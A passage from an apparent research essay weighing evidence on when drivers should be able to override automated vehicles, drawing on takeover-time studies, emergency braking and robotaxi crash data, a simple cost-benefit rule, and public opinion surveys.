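Some evidence suggests that drivers can take over faster. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and calculated an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars. But those drivers were test drivers whose job was to watch for trouble, so the short average probably reflects professional supervision more than any difference between simulators and real cars.

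Average takeover times also obscure the minority of drivers who, as Liang and colleagues note, take much longer than the rest. The researchers want cars to predict how long each driver will need and add a safety margin, instead of giving everyone the same notice. That could improve on the fixed ten seconds in the UN rules for when a motorway section is ending, but it can't give the driver more time before the car reaches the van.

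The averages are rough guides because the reviews' findings partly conflict. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links urgent requests to longer takeover times and heavy traffic to shorter ones. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for both, possibly because researchers define urgency differently and test different mixes of situations. Both reviews found that alerts help.

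### What drivers do with the controls

Drivers who take over quickly don't always take over well. In the review of 51 studies, shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. The most dangerous situations could produce both quick reactions and collisions, so haste may not have caused the crashes. Still, a fast reaction time alone is poor evidence that a driver can prevent a crash.

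Part of the trouble seems to be steering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, had 15 drivers take over on a laboratory rig and steer around an obstacle. The drivers hardly steered in the first second. Between about two and six seconds, they tended to steer too far and then correct themselves. Their steering settled down only after six seconds, in which time a car travelling at 100 km/h covers 167 metres. The sample is small, but if the pattern is typical, a driver who swerves around the van does so during the least steady part of the takeover.

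Judgement suffers too when time is short. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, asked people to respond to a simulated car's suggestions about routes, overtaking and avoiding collisions. The researchers scored each decision by how much people thought they stood to gain or lose from it, taking into account how often the car was right. People's decisions came close to the best score when they had more than 3.5 seconds, but with less time they fell back on simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding a collision whatever the car suggested. With a van ahead, the car would cover 97 metres in 3.5 seconds. Trying to avoid a collision would be sensible, but that instinct would not tell a driver whether to brake or swerve.

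Even a driver who is watching the road may do nothing. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes test-track experiments in which people supervised a highly reliable car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them. Yet 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object. They apparently saw it but didn't realize that they, rather than the car, had to act.

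*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) compared that kind of failure with a planned handover. In one test-track experiment, the car gave no warning, and about a third of drivers crashed, whether or not they had to keep their hands on the wheel. In the other, drivers could stop watching the road, and the car asked them to take over shortly before the hazard became visible. All of them avoided the hazard, and they drove about as well as they did after driving manually. The first experiment probably shares participants with the earlier study, so it is not independent confirmation. Still, the contrast suggests that a timely request matters more than keeping hands on the wheel. But the car can't make that request for a danger it hasn't anticipated, which is when drivers most need the override.

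Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers from Level 2 systems on public roads, excluding those in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started doing so before the system disengaged.

In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

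These drivers did not necessarily make things worse. They stepped in while the gap was shrinking, and braking takes time to work, so the gap might have shrunk just as much or more if the system had stayed on. Wang and Zhou also fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over and applied it to the moments before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster than the model predicted a human driver would. This suggests that many were reacting to braking that was later or weaker than their own would have been. It also suggests that cars should keep checking for a collision after the driver takes over.

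### Drivers in a crash they cannot avoid

Simulators can also show what people do when every option ends in a collision. In *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?*, Pradhan, Jeong and Ross had 16 people drive an ordinary simulated car for 10 to 12 uneventful minutes. A lorry then pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus and came straight at them. The researchers had programmed the brakes to fail at that moment, so drivers could only swerve left into the bus, swerve right into barriers or stay in the lorry's path.

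Nine drivers steered left, three steered right and four didn't swerve. Afterwards, the researchers showed them a video of the situation and asked which response was the most ethical. Eleven of the 16 picked a response that would spare the bus, but only seven had spared it. Half of the participants hadn't done what they called the most ethical option.

With so few people, the difference between 11 and seven was not statistically significant. The drivers may not have noticed that the vehicle beside them was a school bus, and none described the crash as an ethical choice. Fourteen pressed the brake pedal, which suggests that most were trying to stop. The study is therefore weak evidence that people act against their values in a crash, but it does give reason to doubt that a driver's last-second swerve expresses any values.

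Moran (2024), in *Dynamic Modeling of the Human-Autonomy Collaboration in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems (ADAS)*, later put people in simulated emergency takeovers where they had to decide which pedestrians to hit. However, the value they placed on the different victims was related to whom they sacrificed and where they looked, but not to how quickly they reacted. So drivers may be able to act on a preference when the scene is simple and they have already faced several such dilemmas, but neither is true in a first real emergency.

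### Emergency braking on the road

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) works well in traffic at its main task, preventing crashes into the vehicle ahead. In January 2025 PARTS, a partnership through which carmakers share data with NHTSA, published the largest American study so far, which matched 98 million vehicles with police crash reports. Among cars from the 2021 to 2023 model years, those with AEB were involved in 52% fewer of these crashes than comparable cars without it. The reduction was 46% for 2015 to 2017 models, so the technology has improved.

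Carmakers supplied the data and helped run the study, though NHTSA took part and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, did the analysis. The result counts cars that hit the vehicle in front, but not cars that braked unnecessarily and were hit from behind, which is the main way AEB could do harm.

AEB is less effective at protecting people outside vehicles. The same study found only 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others in this group. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reported a larger reduction of 27% in pedestrian crashes, but no benefit on unlit roads at night. On those roads, a driver who sees a pedestrian the sensors miss may therefore still have the best chance of preventing a crash.

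These results support letting the car brake without the driver's approval, but they don't support preventing the driver from overriding it, because drivers in these studies could generally cancel the braking. Most of the benefit comes from cases where the driver hadn't braked or hadn't braked hard enough.

### Driverless fleets

Driverless taxis provide the only large body of evidence on cars whose passengers cannot take over. In 2025 researchers at Waymo published an analysis of 56.7 million miles that its taxis had driven without a human driver up to January of that year. They used police crash records to compare the taxis with human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists.

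Waymo did this research on its own cars, but the crash records are public because NHTSA requires companies to report them. The comparison group is a bigger weakness, because "human drivers" includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and many drove old cars without automatic emergency braking. The relevant comparison for an override is with a sober, attentive person in a modern car.

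A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, published in December 2024, comes closer to answering this question. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's taxis led to 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in the same areas. They still led to 90% fewer than human-driven cars from recent model years, many of which had automatic emergency braking, so the lack of newer safety equipment in older cars explains little of the gap. Swiss Re had its own insurance data, but Waymo employees co-wrote the study.

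Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo had covered 270 million miles by mid-2026. Human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, at the American average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles.

A low crash rate also doesn't show how well a car handles the last few seconds. Waymo's taxis keep to speed limits and leave larger gaps than many people do, so they may get into fewer emergencies. For Waymo's most direct test of the last seconds, from 2022, its researchers simulated 16 collisions from a set of real fatal crashes in Arizona. They replaced the driver who had to respond with either Waymo's software or a model of an ideal human, who is never impaired and never looks away from the danger.

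The software avoided 12 of the 16 crashes, and the ideal human avoided 10. With so few crashes, that difference could easily be chance. If the simulations are realistic, the software's main advantage over people is that it always pays attention, more than that it makes better decisions. The ideal human in the model is also attentive, unlike a passenger who looks up from a book at the last moment.

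The fleets also make errors that a person would easily correct. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, when children could have been crossing. Almost any driver would have known to stop, but the passengers could not use a brake pedal.

### Two test drives in 2018

In two crashes from the same year, people failed in opposite ways. In Tempe, Uber left emergency braking to its operator. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the impact.

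The same car might have avoided the pedestrian without the driver's help if Uber had left Volvo's standard emergency braking on. At the NTSB's request, Volvo simulated how that system would have responded, varying how the pedestrian moved as she crossed. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and slowed to below 10 mph before hitting her in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product, but the margin is large. After the crash, Uber dropped the one-second pause and left Volvo's system on while its own software was driving.

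The other crash happened in October 2018 in Mountain View, California. A Waymo test car was driving itself in the middle lane when a car on its left began to move into its path. According to Waymo's report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, the test driver took over and steered towards the right-hand lane, where a motorcyclist was passing. The collision injured the motorcyclist, who went to hospital.

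John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, wrote that the driver had been concentrating on the car to the left, while the software was also tracking the motorcycle. In the company's simulation, the software would have slowed down and shifted slightly within its lane, and nobody would have been hurt. Nobody outside Waymo appears to have checked the simulation, and the company had an obvious interest in the result. But the account is plausible, since a person can look in only one direction at a time and the car's sensors cover every direction.

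Uber's operator failed to act when the software was wrong, whereas Waymo's test driver, if Waymo's simulation is correct, intervened when the software was about to respond correctly. The Waymo driver was a trained professional who was paying attention, so careful supervision would not have prevented that crash.

### Crashes under partial automation

Investigators of Level 2 crashes mostly find that drivers did too little. In April 2024 NHTSA closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. It set aside cases that lacked data or had another cause, which left 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Investigators could tell how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes, and in 59 of those it had been visible for at least five seconds. That is much longer than the drivers in the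 takeover experiments usually needed.

The investigation also found 111 crashes in which the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off its automated steering. A nudge of the wheel was enough to do this, and the driver didn't realise that the car had stopped steering. In most of the remaining crashes, the car left a slippery road.

More recent cases involve BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles on motorways at night, in Texas and Pennsylvania, and three people died. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation in January 2025, it reported that Ford had limited how the cruise control responded to stationary objects at 62 mph and above, to avoid braking for false alarms. That speed is 100 km/h, the speed of the car approaching the van, so a driver who assumed BlueCruise would stop for the van could have been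 wrong.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two Chinese crashes from 2022 that follow a similar pattern. In one, a Level 2 car took a motorway exit without slowing for the curve, and its assistance switched off with no warning. The driver swerved only just before hitting the guardrail. In the other, a car ran into a vehicle in a roadworks zone without prompting the driver to take over. When the researchers recreated such situations on a test track with two Level 2 cars, neither car prompted the driver to take over in any test, though both gave warnings in some.

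In all these cases the driver was supposed to be the safeguard. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that long periods of supervision make people much worse at taking back control. But crash files leave out all the drivers who braked in time, so they can't show how often a driver's override prevents a crash.

### When an override helps

Both kinds of failure fit into a simple rule. Letting the driver overrule the car reduces harm if:

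*c* × *h* × *B* > (1 − *c*) × *f* × *L*

Here *c* is the chance that the car responds wrongly to an emergency, *h* is the chance that the driver then rescues the situation, and *B* is the harm that a rescue averts. On the right side, *f* is the chance that the driver intervenes harmfully when the car is right, and *L* is the harm this causes. Uber needed its operator to make the kind of rescue described on the left side, while the harmful intervention on the right is probably what happened in Mountain View.

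The numbers below are illustrative. They treat the harm averted and the harm caused as equal, so *B* and *L* cancel out:

| | Reliable car, unprepared driver | Unreliable car, attentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Car is wrong (*c*) | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Driver rescues it (*h*) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Driver intervenes harmfully (*f*) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Crashes averted per 1,000 emergencies | 4 | 150 |
| Crashes caused per 1,000 emergencies | 49 | 35 |

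With the reliable car, the override causes about 12 times as many crashes as it prevents, even though only one driver in 20 intervenes harmfully. This is because the car is usually right, so drivers have 980 chances to spoil a good response and only 20 to correct a bad one. With the unreliable car, the same override prevents about four times as many crashes as it causes.

When *B* and *L* are equal, the break-even point is *c* = *f* ÷ (*f* + *h*). The first car would have to be wrong in more than 20% of emergencies before the override prevented more harm than it caused, and the second in more than about 9%.

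The real value of *h* depends heavily on how much time the driver has. On the test track, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the object that the car had ignored, which would put *h* at about 0.7 for people who were supervising and had a clear view. For someone who looks up from a book 70 metres from the van, it is close to zero. The least certain input is *f*. Researchers have rarely measured harmful interventions in cars that were responding correctly, so the 5% in the table could be several times too high or too low.

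The harms may also be unequal. If the car would hit the van at low speed but the driver's swerve would throw a motorcyclist into traffic, *L* is much larger than *B*. If *L* is five times *B*, the override would do more harm than good even in the unreliable car.

The rule also supports different decisions for different controls. Braking harder than necessary usually causes little harm, apart from the risk of a collision from behind, so there is a strong case for always letting the driver add braking. Steering into another lane or cancelling the brakes with the accelerator can do far more damage. A car that always accepts the driver's braking but resists a swerve towards a motorcycle it has detected would keep much of the benefit of an override with less risk of harm, and UN Regulation 157 already permits that design.

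At Level 2, the driver should keep the ability to override the car, because the software often misjudges stationary obstacles at high speed and may not respond to them at all. In a driverless taxi with a safety record like Waymo's, giving passengers a steering wheel they could grab when startled would probably cause more crashes than it prevented.

The decision is harder at Level 3, because the same car may be reliable on a clear motorway and unreliable in fog or roadworks. Designers could give the driver more authority when the software is less certain of what it has detected. That would help only if the software's certainty drops when it is likely to be wrong. If the software were highly certain that a lane was empty when it held a van, the car would resist a driver who was right to avoid it.

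## What people say about overriding the car

People may want to be able to override the car even if overriding causes more crashes than it prevents. How many say they want this depends heavily on the question asked. In one American survey, about 95% wanted a completely self-driving car to have a steering wheel and pedals, or some other controls. In another, only 49% thought a driver should be able to override emergency braking. These results are compatible because someone can want controls in the car without wanting drivers to override it in an emergency.

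### Four features, with a higher risk of collision

The most direct evidence is a 2017 online survey of 1,252 people in the United States and 500 in South Korea, reported in the Open Roboethics Institute's *Changing Roles and Responsibilities*. The institute, a Vancouver think tank, designed the survey with the Korea Transport Institute, a government research body that also paid for it.

Four of the questions described a safety feature that steps in to prevent a crash. Each asked whether a driver should be able to override the feature, "even if it means there will be a higher risk of collision". The rest of the respondents were unsure or gave another answer:

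| What the car does | Example of an override | US, yes / no | South Korea, yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes hard for an object ahead, as late as it safely can | Pressing the accelerator | 49% / 30% | 36% / 25% |
| Steers back when the driver turns right towards an unseen cyclist | Pressing the brake | 44% / 40% | 36% / 45% |
| Brakes when the driver turns left across oncoming traffic | Continuing the turn | 46% / 37% | 32% / 45% |
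| Moves off to avoid being hit from behind | Stopping the car again | 49% / 32% | 43% / 38% |

For every feature, fewer than half of the US participants said they prefer the driver to take over when a crash is possible. The institute reports that "the majority of the US participants" prefer this, but that is true only among those who answered yes or no, of whom 52% to 62% said yes, depending on the feature.

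The institute also says that South Koreans on the whole thought a human should not intervene. That matches their answers to the two questions about turning, where 45% opposed an override. For the other two features, more South Koreans supported an override than opposed one.

South Koreans and Americans answered the emergency braking question differently mostly because more South Koreans were unsure (39%). A smaller share of South Koreans than Americans said no. Among people who answered yes or no, 59% of South Koreans and 62% of Americans said yes. Only about 20% of South Koreans were unsure on each of the other questions, so they may have found the braking question hard to follow.

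In both countries, opposition to letting the driver override the car was strongest when the driver had started a dangerous turn. That makes sense, because a driver who continues the turn is persisting in a mistake, whereas one who cancels emergency braking might have seen a way out. UN Regulation 157 makes a similar distinction by letting a Level 3 car suppress a driver's input that would cause a collision.

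The survey asked about "a driver", so respondents may have pictured someone else's mistake. People may feel differently when the car blocks their own manoeuvre, as drivers in Inagaki's simulator did when the car stopped them from changing lanes.

The wording causes other problems too. The question about the cyclist gives braking as its example of an override, but braking would hardly endanger the cyclist. Some people who said yes may only have meant that a driver should always be able to slow down. "A higher risk" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 50%. Some respondents probably also imagined a case in which the car was wrong. A driver could be right to override the car in that case even if overrides increase the risk on average.

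The questions were about what drivers should be able to do, but the institute wrote in its introduction that Americans "preferred to take over control". People can support a right to override the car without wanting to use it. Drivers can already cancel emergency braking in most cars, so the 30% of Americans who said no favoured removing an existing option.

Survey respondents also considered whether owners should be allowed to refuse safety-related software updates, a slower way to overrule the manufacturer. In one question, the owner wanted to wait and see whether the updates made cars safer. This time a majority in both countries would let him refuse, though many South Koreans would allow it only for a limited time. Refusing an update can also make a crash more likely, but respondents were told only that the updates "claim to improve" safety, so they may have taken this risk less seriously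 than the higher risk of collision in the override questions.

### Interviews in Canada

The institute then interviewed 23 Canadian drivers for *Public Perception and Ethics of Implementing Cars with Automated Features* (2018). It asked whether they would want to be able to override automated features, and if so, when and why. To the researchers' surprise, many did not want to take over once a feature had activated. Some thought human reactions were too slow, and others were happy to give up control if that made them and other people safer.

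The institute doesn't say how many people felt this way, and the group was not typical of Canadian drivers. The researchers found participants mainly through social media and word of mouth, and 14 of the 23 were 35 or younger. One of the institute's directors was Jason Millar, who has argued for leaving life-and-death choices to the person in the car, so the interviewers probably didn't nudge participants towards giving up control.

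The interviewees' views were also less settled than that finding suggests. When discussing driving lessons, they said that anyone in a vehicle should be able to take control in an emergency. This is consistent with not wanting to take over, since people can want the option and hope never to use it.

The interviewee in one transcript trusted robots more than people and wanted a car that would take the wheel when a crash was about to happen. But when the interviewer asked about overriding a car that changed lanes or slowed down, the same person wanted "complete override on every single thing it does". They said they had never used such features and were answering "out of more like a state of fear", and that they would change their answer a lot if they knew how the system worked.

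That is only one person, but few people in 2018 had much experience of being overruled by a car. When people without that experience ask for an override, they may mean that they don't yet know whether to trust the system, but a survey would record only a yes.

### A steering wheel in a self-driving car

*Motorists' Preferences for Different Levels of Vehicle Automation* (Schoettle and Sivak, 2016) reports a University of Michigan online survey of 618 American drivers. It asked whether they would prefer a completely self-driving car to still have a steering wheel and pedals, "or some other controls", so that a driver could take control "if desired". 94.5% said yes, compared with 96.2% in the same survey a year earlier. The answer hardly varied with age or sex.

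People can easily say yes to this question because it mentions no price, added risk or emergency. They might want the controls to drive for fun, park on a friend's lawn or get away from a flooded road. "Some other controls" might include a stop button. The University of Michigan's *Vehicle automation*, a news release about the survey, omitted that phrase and reported that 95% wanted a steering wheel and pedals, which makes their answer sound more specific than it was.

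Most people who want a completely self-driving car also want a way to take control of it. Only 15.5% of respondents preferred a completely self-driving car for themselves, while 38.7% preferred a partially self-driving one and 45.8% preferred neither. Since 5.5% of all respondents rejected controls, at least 10% must have wanted both a completely self-driving car and controls, which is nearly two-thirds of those who preferred such a car.

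A poll by the consulting firm AlixPartners from the same year shows how much a question's format can affect the answers. According to Fortune (2016), nearly three-quarters of the poll's 1,517 respondents supported fully autonomous vehicles, and 90% liked the idea of a partly automated car if they could take over "when necessary". Fortune contrasts this with the much lower figures from Michigan. But Schoettle and Sivak made people choose one of three levels of automation, while AlixPartners respondents could evidently approve of more than one kind of car. The words "when necessary" also make it hard to say no, because few people would refuse control they needed.

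The gap between the Michigan survey and the two-country survey is about 45 percentage points among Americans. Both surveys were online. They took place about a year apart, so a change in public opinion is unlikely to explain much of the gap. The wording probably explains most of it, but the questions differ in several ways. The Michigan question was about taking control of a fully self-driving car at any time, with no stated downside. The 2017 questions were about a car with a driver, in an emergency, with a higher risk of collision. To find out which difference matters most, researchers would have to change one part of the question at a time and give each version to a random share of respondents.

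Other wordings can also produce very high support for driver control. About 91% of the Korean students in Ju and Kim's study chose it, more than twice the highest South Korean share in the 2017 survey.

### Being told and being asked

Many people want to know what the car is doing, whether or not they want to change what it does. The Canadian interviewees wanted to know what the car would do and when, so they could respond in time if they had to. Most did not need to know how the feature worked.

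Robohub's *How do you want to interface with your autonomous car?* (2014) found a similar wish among the robotics website's readers. When a car departed from its planned actions, 77% wanted it to alert them by voice or sound, and only 2% didn't care how it alerted them. About 70% wanted to see what the car could see. These readers chose to take part and were probably keener on technology than most people, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the public wants. Their reasons are more useful. Most who gave one wanted reassurance or a way to check the car, and one reader wanted to know that it "isn't missing anything that can lead to accident". Someone who checks for missed hazards presumably also wants to be able to act on them.

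*What a Driver Wants* (Park, Moore and Sirkin, 2020) reportedly found that 94% of people wanted an alert, while 64% wanted to approve the car's decision or take over. If these figures are right, at least 30% wanted an alert but were content to let the car decide. The figures are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than the surveys above.

Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, used a more detailed scale:

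- 0: the person acts without help
- 1: the person acts, and the car offers suggestions
- 2: the car acts once the person approves
- 3: the car acts unless the person vetoes it
- 4: the car acts by itself

The researchers asked 126 people, nearly all of them in Germany, which level they would prefer for each of 14 functions. Most functions averaged between 1 and 2, so people leaned towards suggestions or approval. Overtaking the vehicle ahead averaged 1.48, close to adjusting the seat at 1.58. Weather updates had the highest average, at 2.77.

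People wanted about the same say over overtaking as over adjusting the seat, although overtaking is far more likely to kill someone. Their answers may therefore reflect a general wish to be asked more than a judgement about danger. Zepf and colleagues deliberately gave no scenarios, so respondents had to imagine the traffic. None of the 14 functions in the study was an emergency manoeuvre.

Getting the driver's approval would be hard in an emergency, because drivers in Walch and colleagues' simulator took much longer to choose than the three seconds before the car reaches the van. Zhang and colleagues found that people who are short of time tend to simply follow the car's suggestion or avoid it. An approval given that way adds almost nothing to the car's own decision. A veto is more realistic because the car can start braking while the driver decides, but vetoing an action the car has already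 started is the same as an ordinary override.

Participants in the simulator study by George and colleagues said continuous access to the steering wheel made them feel in control, and they named this separately from how easy it was to override the car. One participant felt less in control because they couldn't influence the speed. A carmaker could partly satisfy the wish to feel in control without letting the driver overrule the car every time, for example by keeping the steering wheel and always accepting extra braking.

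### What drivers do when they can intervene

People who want an override won't necessarily use it. *Take the Wheel* (Mok, Johns and colleagues, 2016) describes two studies in Stanford University's driving simulator, with 40 people in each. In the first, 20 of the adults rode in a self-driving car that weaved within its lane four times for ten seconds each, twice at 35 mph and twice at 70 mph.

All 20 participants could switch off the automation by pressing a button on the steering wheel. Half could also grab the wheel to correct the car briefly, and the automation resumed when they let go. Nine of the ten people with this option intervened at least once, compared with five of the ten who could only switch the automation off. The groups were small, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 20.

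Several drivers said the car wasn't driving badly enough to make them turn the automation off. One found the weaving "bearable" because the car stayed between the lines. Drivers might make more small corrections with Super Cruise than in a Tesla, because Super Cruise resumes steering after each one. If that difference is real, people's willingness to override depends on what they have to do afterwards.

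People who could briefly correct the car rated its automated driving as less safe than people who could only switch it off. Mok and colleagues think this was because the car made a sharp correction when people let go of the wheel. A badly designed override can therefore make people uneasy even when it gives them the control they ask for in surveys.

Four of the five people who intervened without the extra option grabbed the wheel first, even though the researchers had told them that only the button would work. In the second study, one person turned the disconnected wheel almost 90 degrees and held it there. A car that keeps its steering wheel but disconnects it in an emergency would probably confuse many drivers in the same way, and they would try to steer when they should perhaps be braking.

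The second study tested 20 high school students and 20 people aged 60 to 77, all in the weaving car. Thirteen of the students intervened, about the same proportion as the adults. Only six of the older people did, three in each group, so being able to make a brief correction made no difference to them. All the older people said they had noticed the poor driving, but many trusted the car. They rated its driving 3.65 out of 5 and their own 2.80, partly because they found the simulator hard to steer.

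In the Michigan survey, 95% of drivers aged 60 or over wanted controls in a completely self-driving car. In the Stanford simulator, 30% of people in roughly that age group used the controls when the car drove badly. The studies involved different people in different situations, so the gap can't show how far individuals' actions differ from what they say they want. But it is consistent with many people wanting controls mainly as a backup. The researchers had also told the simulator participants that they were helping to train the car and should let it do most of the driving, which probably discouraged some from stepping in.

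Weaving within a lane is annoying but seldom dangerous. Even on the test track with the cardboard box, however, only two of 34 drivers intervened, a much smaller share than the 49% of Americans who thought drivers should be able to override emergency braking. But the drivers on the track were judging one moderate manoeuvre that was going well, while survey respondents were judging a general rule.

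Most voluntary takeovers on real roads have little to do with emergencies. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) covers 17 drivers who used a speed-control system on their commutes and noted why they took over. The most common reason was that they wanted the car to drive more the way they liked. Drivers who took over more often tended to be less satisfied with the system. These takeovers are poor evidence that drivers want an emergency override, since many would disappear if the car drove the way its owner liked.

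People can also welcome a car that takes control from them. In *Adaptive automation*, 31 people tried three arrangements in a driving simulator. In the "Backup" condition, the driver steered, but the car took over whenever the driver looked away from the road. In the "Forced" condition, the car steered and gave the wheel back whenever the driver looked away. In the third, the driver did all the steering.

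Afterwards, 22 people liked Backup best, where the car stepped in without asking. Eight preferred to steer throughout without such help, and one preferred Forced. Forced was likely to do badly because it made people steer just when they weren't looking, so comparing Backup with steering throughout is more useful. Only three people commented that they would prefer to change control manually. But the car took over when the driver was busy with something else, so it rarely went against anything the driver was trying to do. The study therefore supports emergency braking for inattentive drivers, but provides much less evidence about a car that resists a deliberate swerve.

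### Little recent evidence

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked who should prevail when the driver and the car disagree in an emergency. Recent American surveys cover related subjects. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) describes a poll by Cox Automotive, a company that serves the car trade, in which most people still wanted the option of taking the wheel if they had a self-driving car. Broderick (2026) writes in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* that many Americans aren't ready to give up the wheel completely. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) covers people's experience of driverless cars and how comfortable they are with riding in them.

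The Cox and Pew surveys differ even on how many people have ridden in a driverless car, with about one in five in the Cox survey and 5% in Pew's. Pew ran its survey in February and Marketplace reported the Cox results in October, but the spread of robotaxis over a few months can hardly explain a fourfold difference. Pew's figure is probably closer to the truth because its sample represents all American adults. People who have ridden in a robotaxi may well feel differently about needing a steering wheel, which is a reason to treat the Cox result on taking the wheel with some caution.

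Even so, people still seem to want controls. Nearly all the American drivers surveyed in 2015 and 2016 wanted them, and so did most people in the Cox survey a decade later. It is unclear whether people still want to override the car when doing so raises the risk of a collision, because the direct evidence is nine years old. In 2017 hardly anyone had ridden in a car with an empty driver's seat, and far fewer people than today had felt a car brake by itself. Opinion could have moved in either direction since then, because emergency braking will have saved some drivers from a crash and braked hard for no reason with others.

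A new survey should also ask a better question. It could give numbers instead of "a higher risk", for example that in every 1,000 emergencies, overrides prevent four crashes and cause 49. It could ask separately about braking harder, swerving and cancelling the brakes, since someone might want to allow only harder braking. And it could ask half of the respondents about their own car and the other half about an oncoming car.

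## How risk and blame change people's answers

Most survey questions about overriding the car leave out who would get hurt and who would take the blame. In one Korean study, far fewer people said they would take over when the car was about to hit pedestrians than when it was about to kill the driver. The evidence on blame is less direct, but it suggests that people blame drivers who failed to override the car, even when they had little chance of doing so in time.

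### A cliff or a group of pedestrians

Ju and Kim gave 500 students at five universities in Seoul their dilemma, in which one road leads off a cliff and the other into pedestrians. Half read a description. The other half watched the drive on video, after three practice videos that showed the car always took the road it announced. In the last practice video, rocks partly blocked the safe road and the car drove off the cliff.

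The students could leave the decision to the car, take over and drive off the cliff, or take over and drive into the pedestrians. When the car announced that it would take the cliff road, 88.2% said they would take over. They were then asked to imagine that it had announced the road with the pedestrians instead, and 59.4% said they would. Results were similar for the video and the text.

Some students took over to change the outcome, while others took over only to do what the car was about to do anyway. Among those who wanted the same road as the car, 77.4% took over when it was heading for the cliff and 34.3% when it was heading for the pedestrians. Together, the published percentages imply these numbers:

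| Student's choice | Car heading for the cliff | Car heading for the pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the car | 59 (12%) | 203 (41%) |
| Take over and drive off the cliff | 202 (40%) | 191 (38%) |
| Take over and hit the pedestrians | 239 (48%) | 106 (21%) |

In the strangest result, 202 students said they would take the wheel from a car heading for the cliff and then drive off the cliff themselves. Self-preservation, which Ju and Kim give as the reason for the high takeover rate, can't explain this choice. Perhaps these students wanted the sacrifice to be their own act, or hoped for an escape that the question had ruled out. The answer options may also have contributed, because two of them named a road, and students who had settled on the cliff may simply have picked the one that mentioned the cliff. But that would have raised the takeover rate in both versions, so it doesn't explain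 the gap between 77.4% and 34.3%.

Part of that gap may also come from a difference in how much the two groups of students like being in control. The first figure is for students who were willing to die for the pedestrians, and the second is for students who preferred to live.

The car's plan also affected who died, even though the students could always override it. The pedestrians died in 48% of the answers when the car was heading for the cliff, but in 62% when it was heading for them. So even if designers give the driver the last word, they still influence who dies by choosing what the car does when nobody intervenes.

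Ju and Kim want cars to encourage drivers to take over. They suggest that a car could announce its plan when the driver is in danger but not when the driver is safe, so that drivers don't just leave the decision to the car. This seems a bad idea, since 191 students in the study took over to save the pedestrians because they knew where the car was going.

### Control without responsibility

Ju and Kim also asked what the students would want from a car of their own and who should be responsible for a crash. Their published table implies these totals:

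- About 91% wanted the driver to have control in an emergency, and the rest wanted the car to have it.
- 70% wanted the car always to put the driver's safety first, and 30% wanted it to sacrifice the driver if that would save many pedestrians.
- If an accident resulted from a conflict between the driver's judgement and the car's, 54% held the driver responsible and 46% held the car responsible.

The totals imply that at least 37% of students wanted the driver to have control but held the car responsible when the two disagreed. Some of them probably wanted the power to decide without having to answer for the result. Blaming the car could make sense if, for example, it had resisted a driver who was right, but the question didn't mention resistance.

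The totals also imply that at least 22% chose the cliff when the car was heading there, but wanted their own car to always protect the driver. Bonnefon and colleagues found a similar difference between the car people approved of and the car they would buy.

Of the 203 students who left the decision to the car and let it hit the pedestrians, 173 (85%) still said that the driver should have control in emergencies. The 91% is therefore good evidence that these students wanted an override, but poor evidence that they would use it.

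It is also weak evidence about drivers in general. The students were 18 to 37 years old, with an average age of 23, and 29% had no driving licence. They had to choose between the driver and the car, whereas respondents in the Open Roboethics Institute's 2017 survey could say they were unsure. Everyone answered the cliff version first, so some students may have changed their answer to the second version because its wording stressed the contrast. Most importantly, the choice was hypothetical and had no time limit. Ju and Kim themselves expect that what people would do on the road differs from these answers.

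### A computer making the decision

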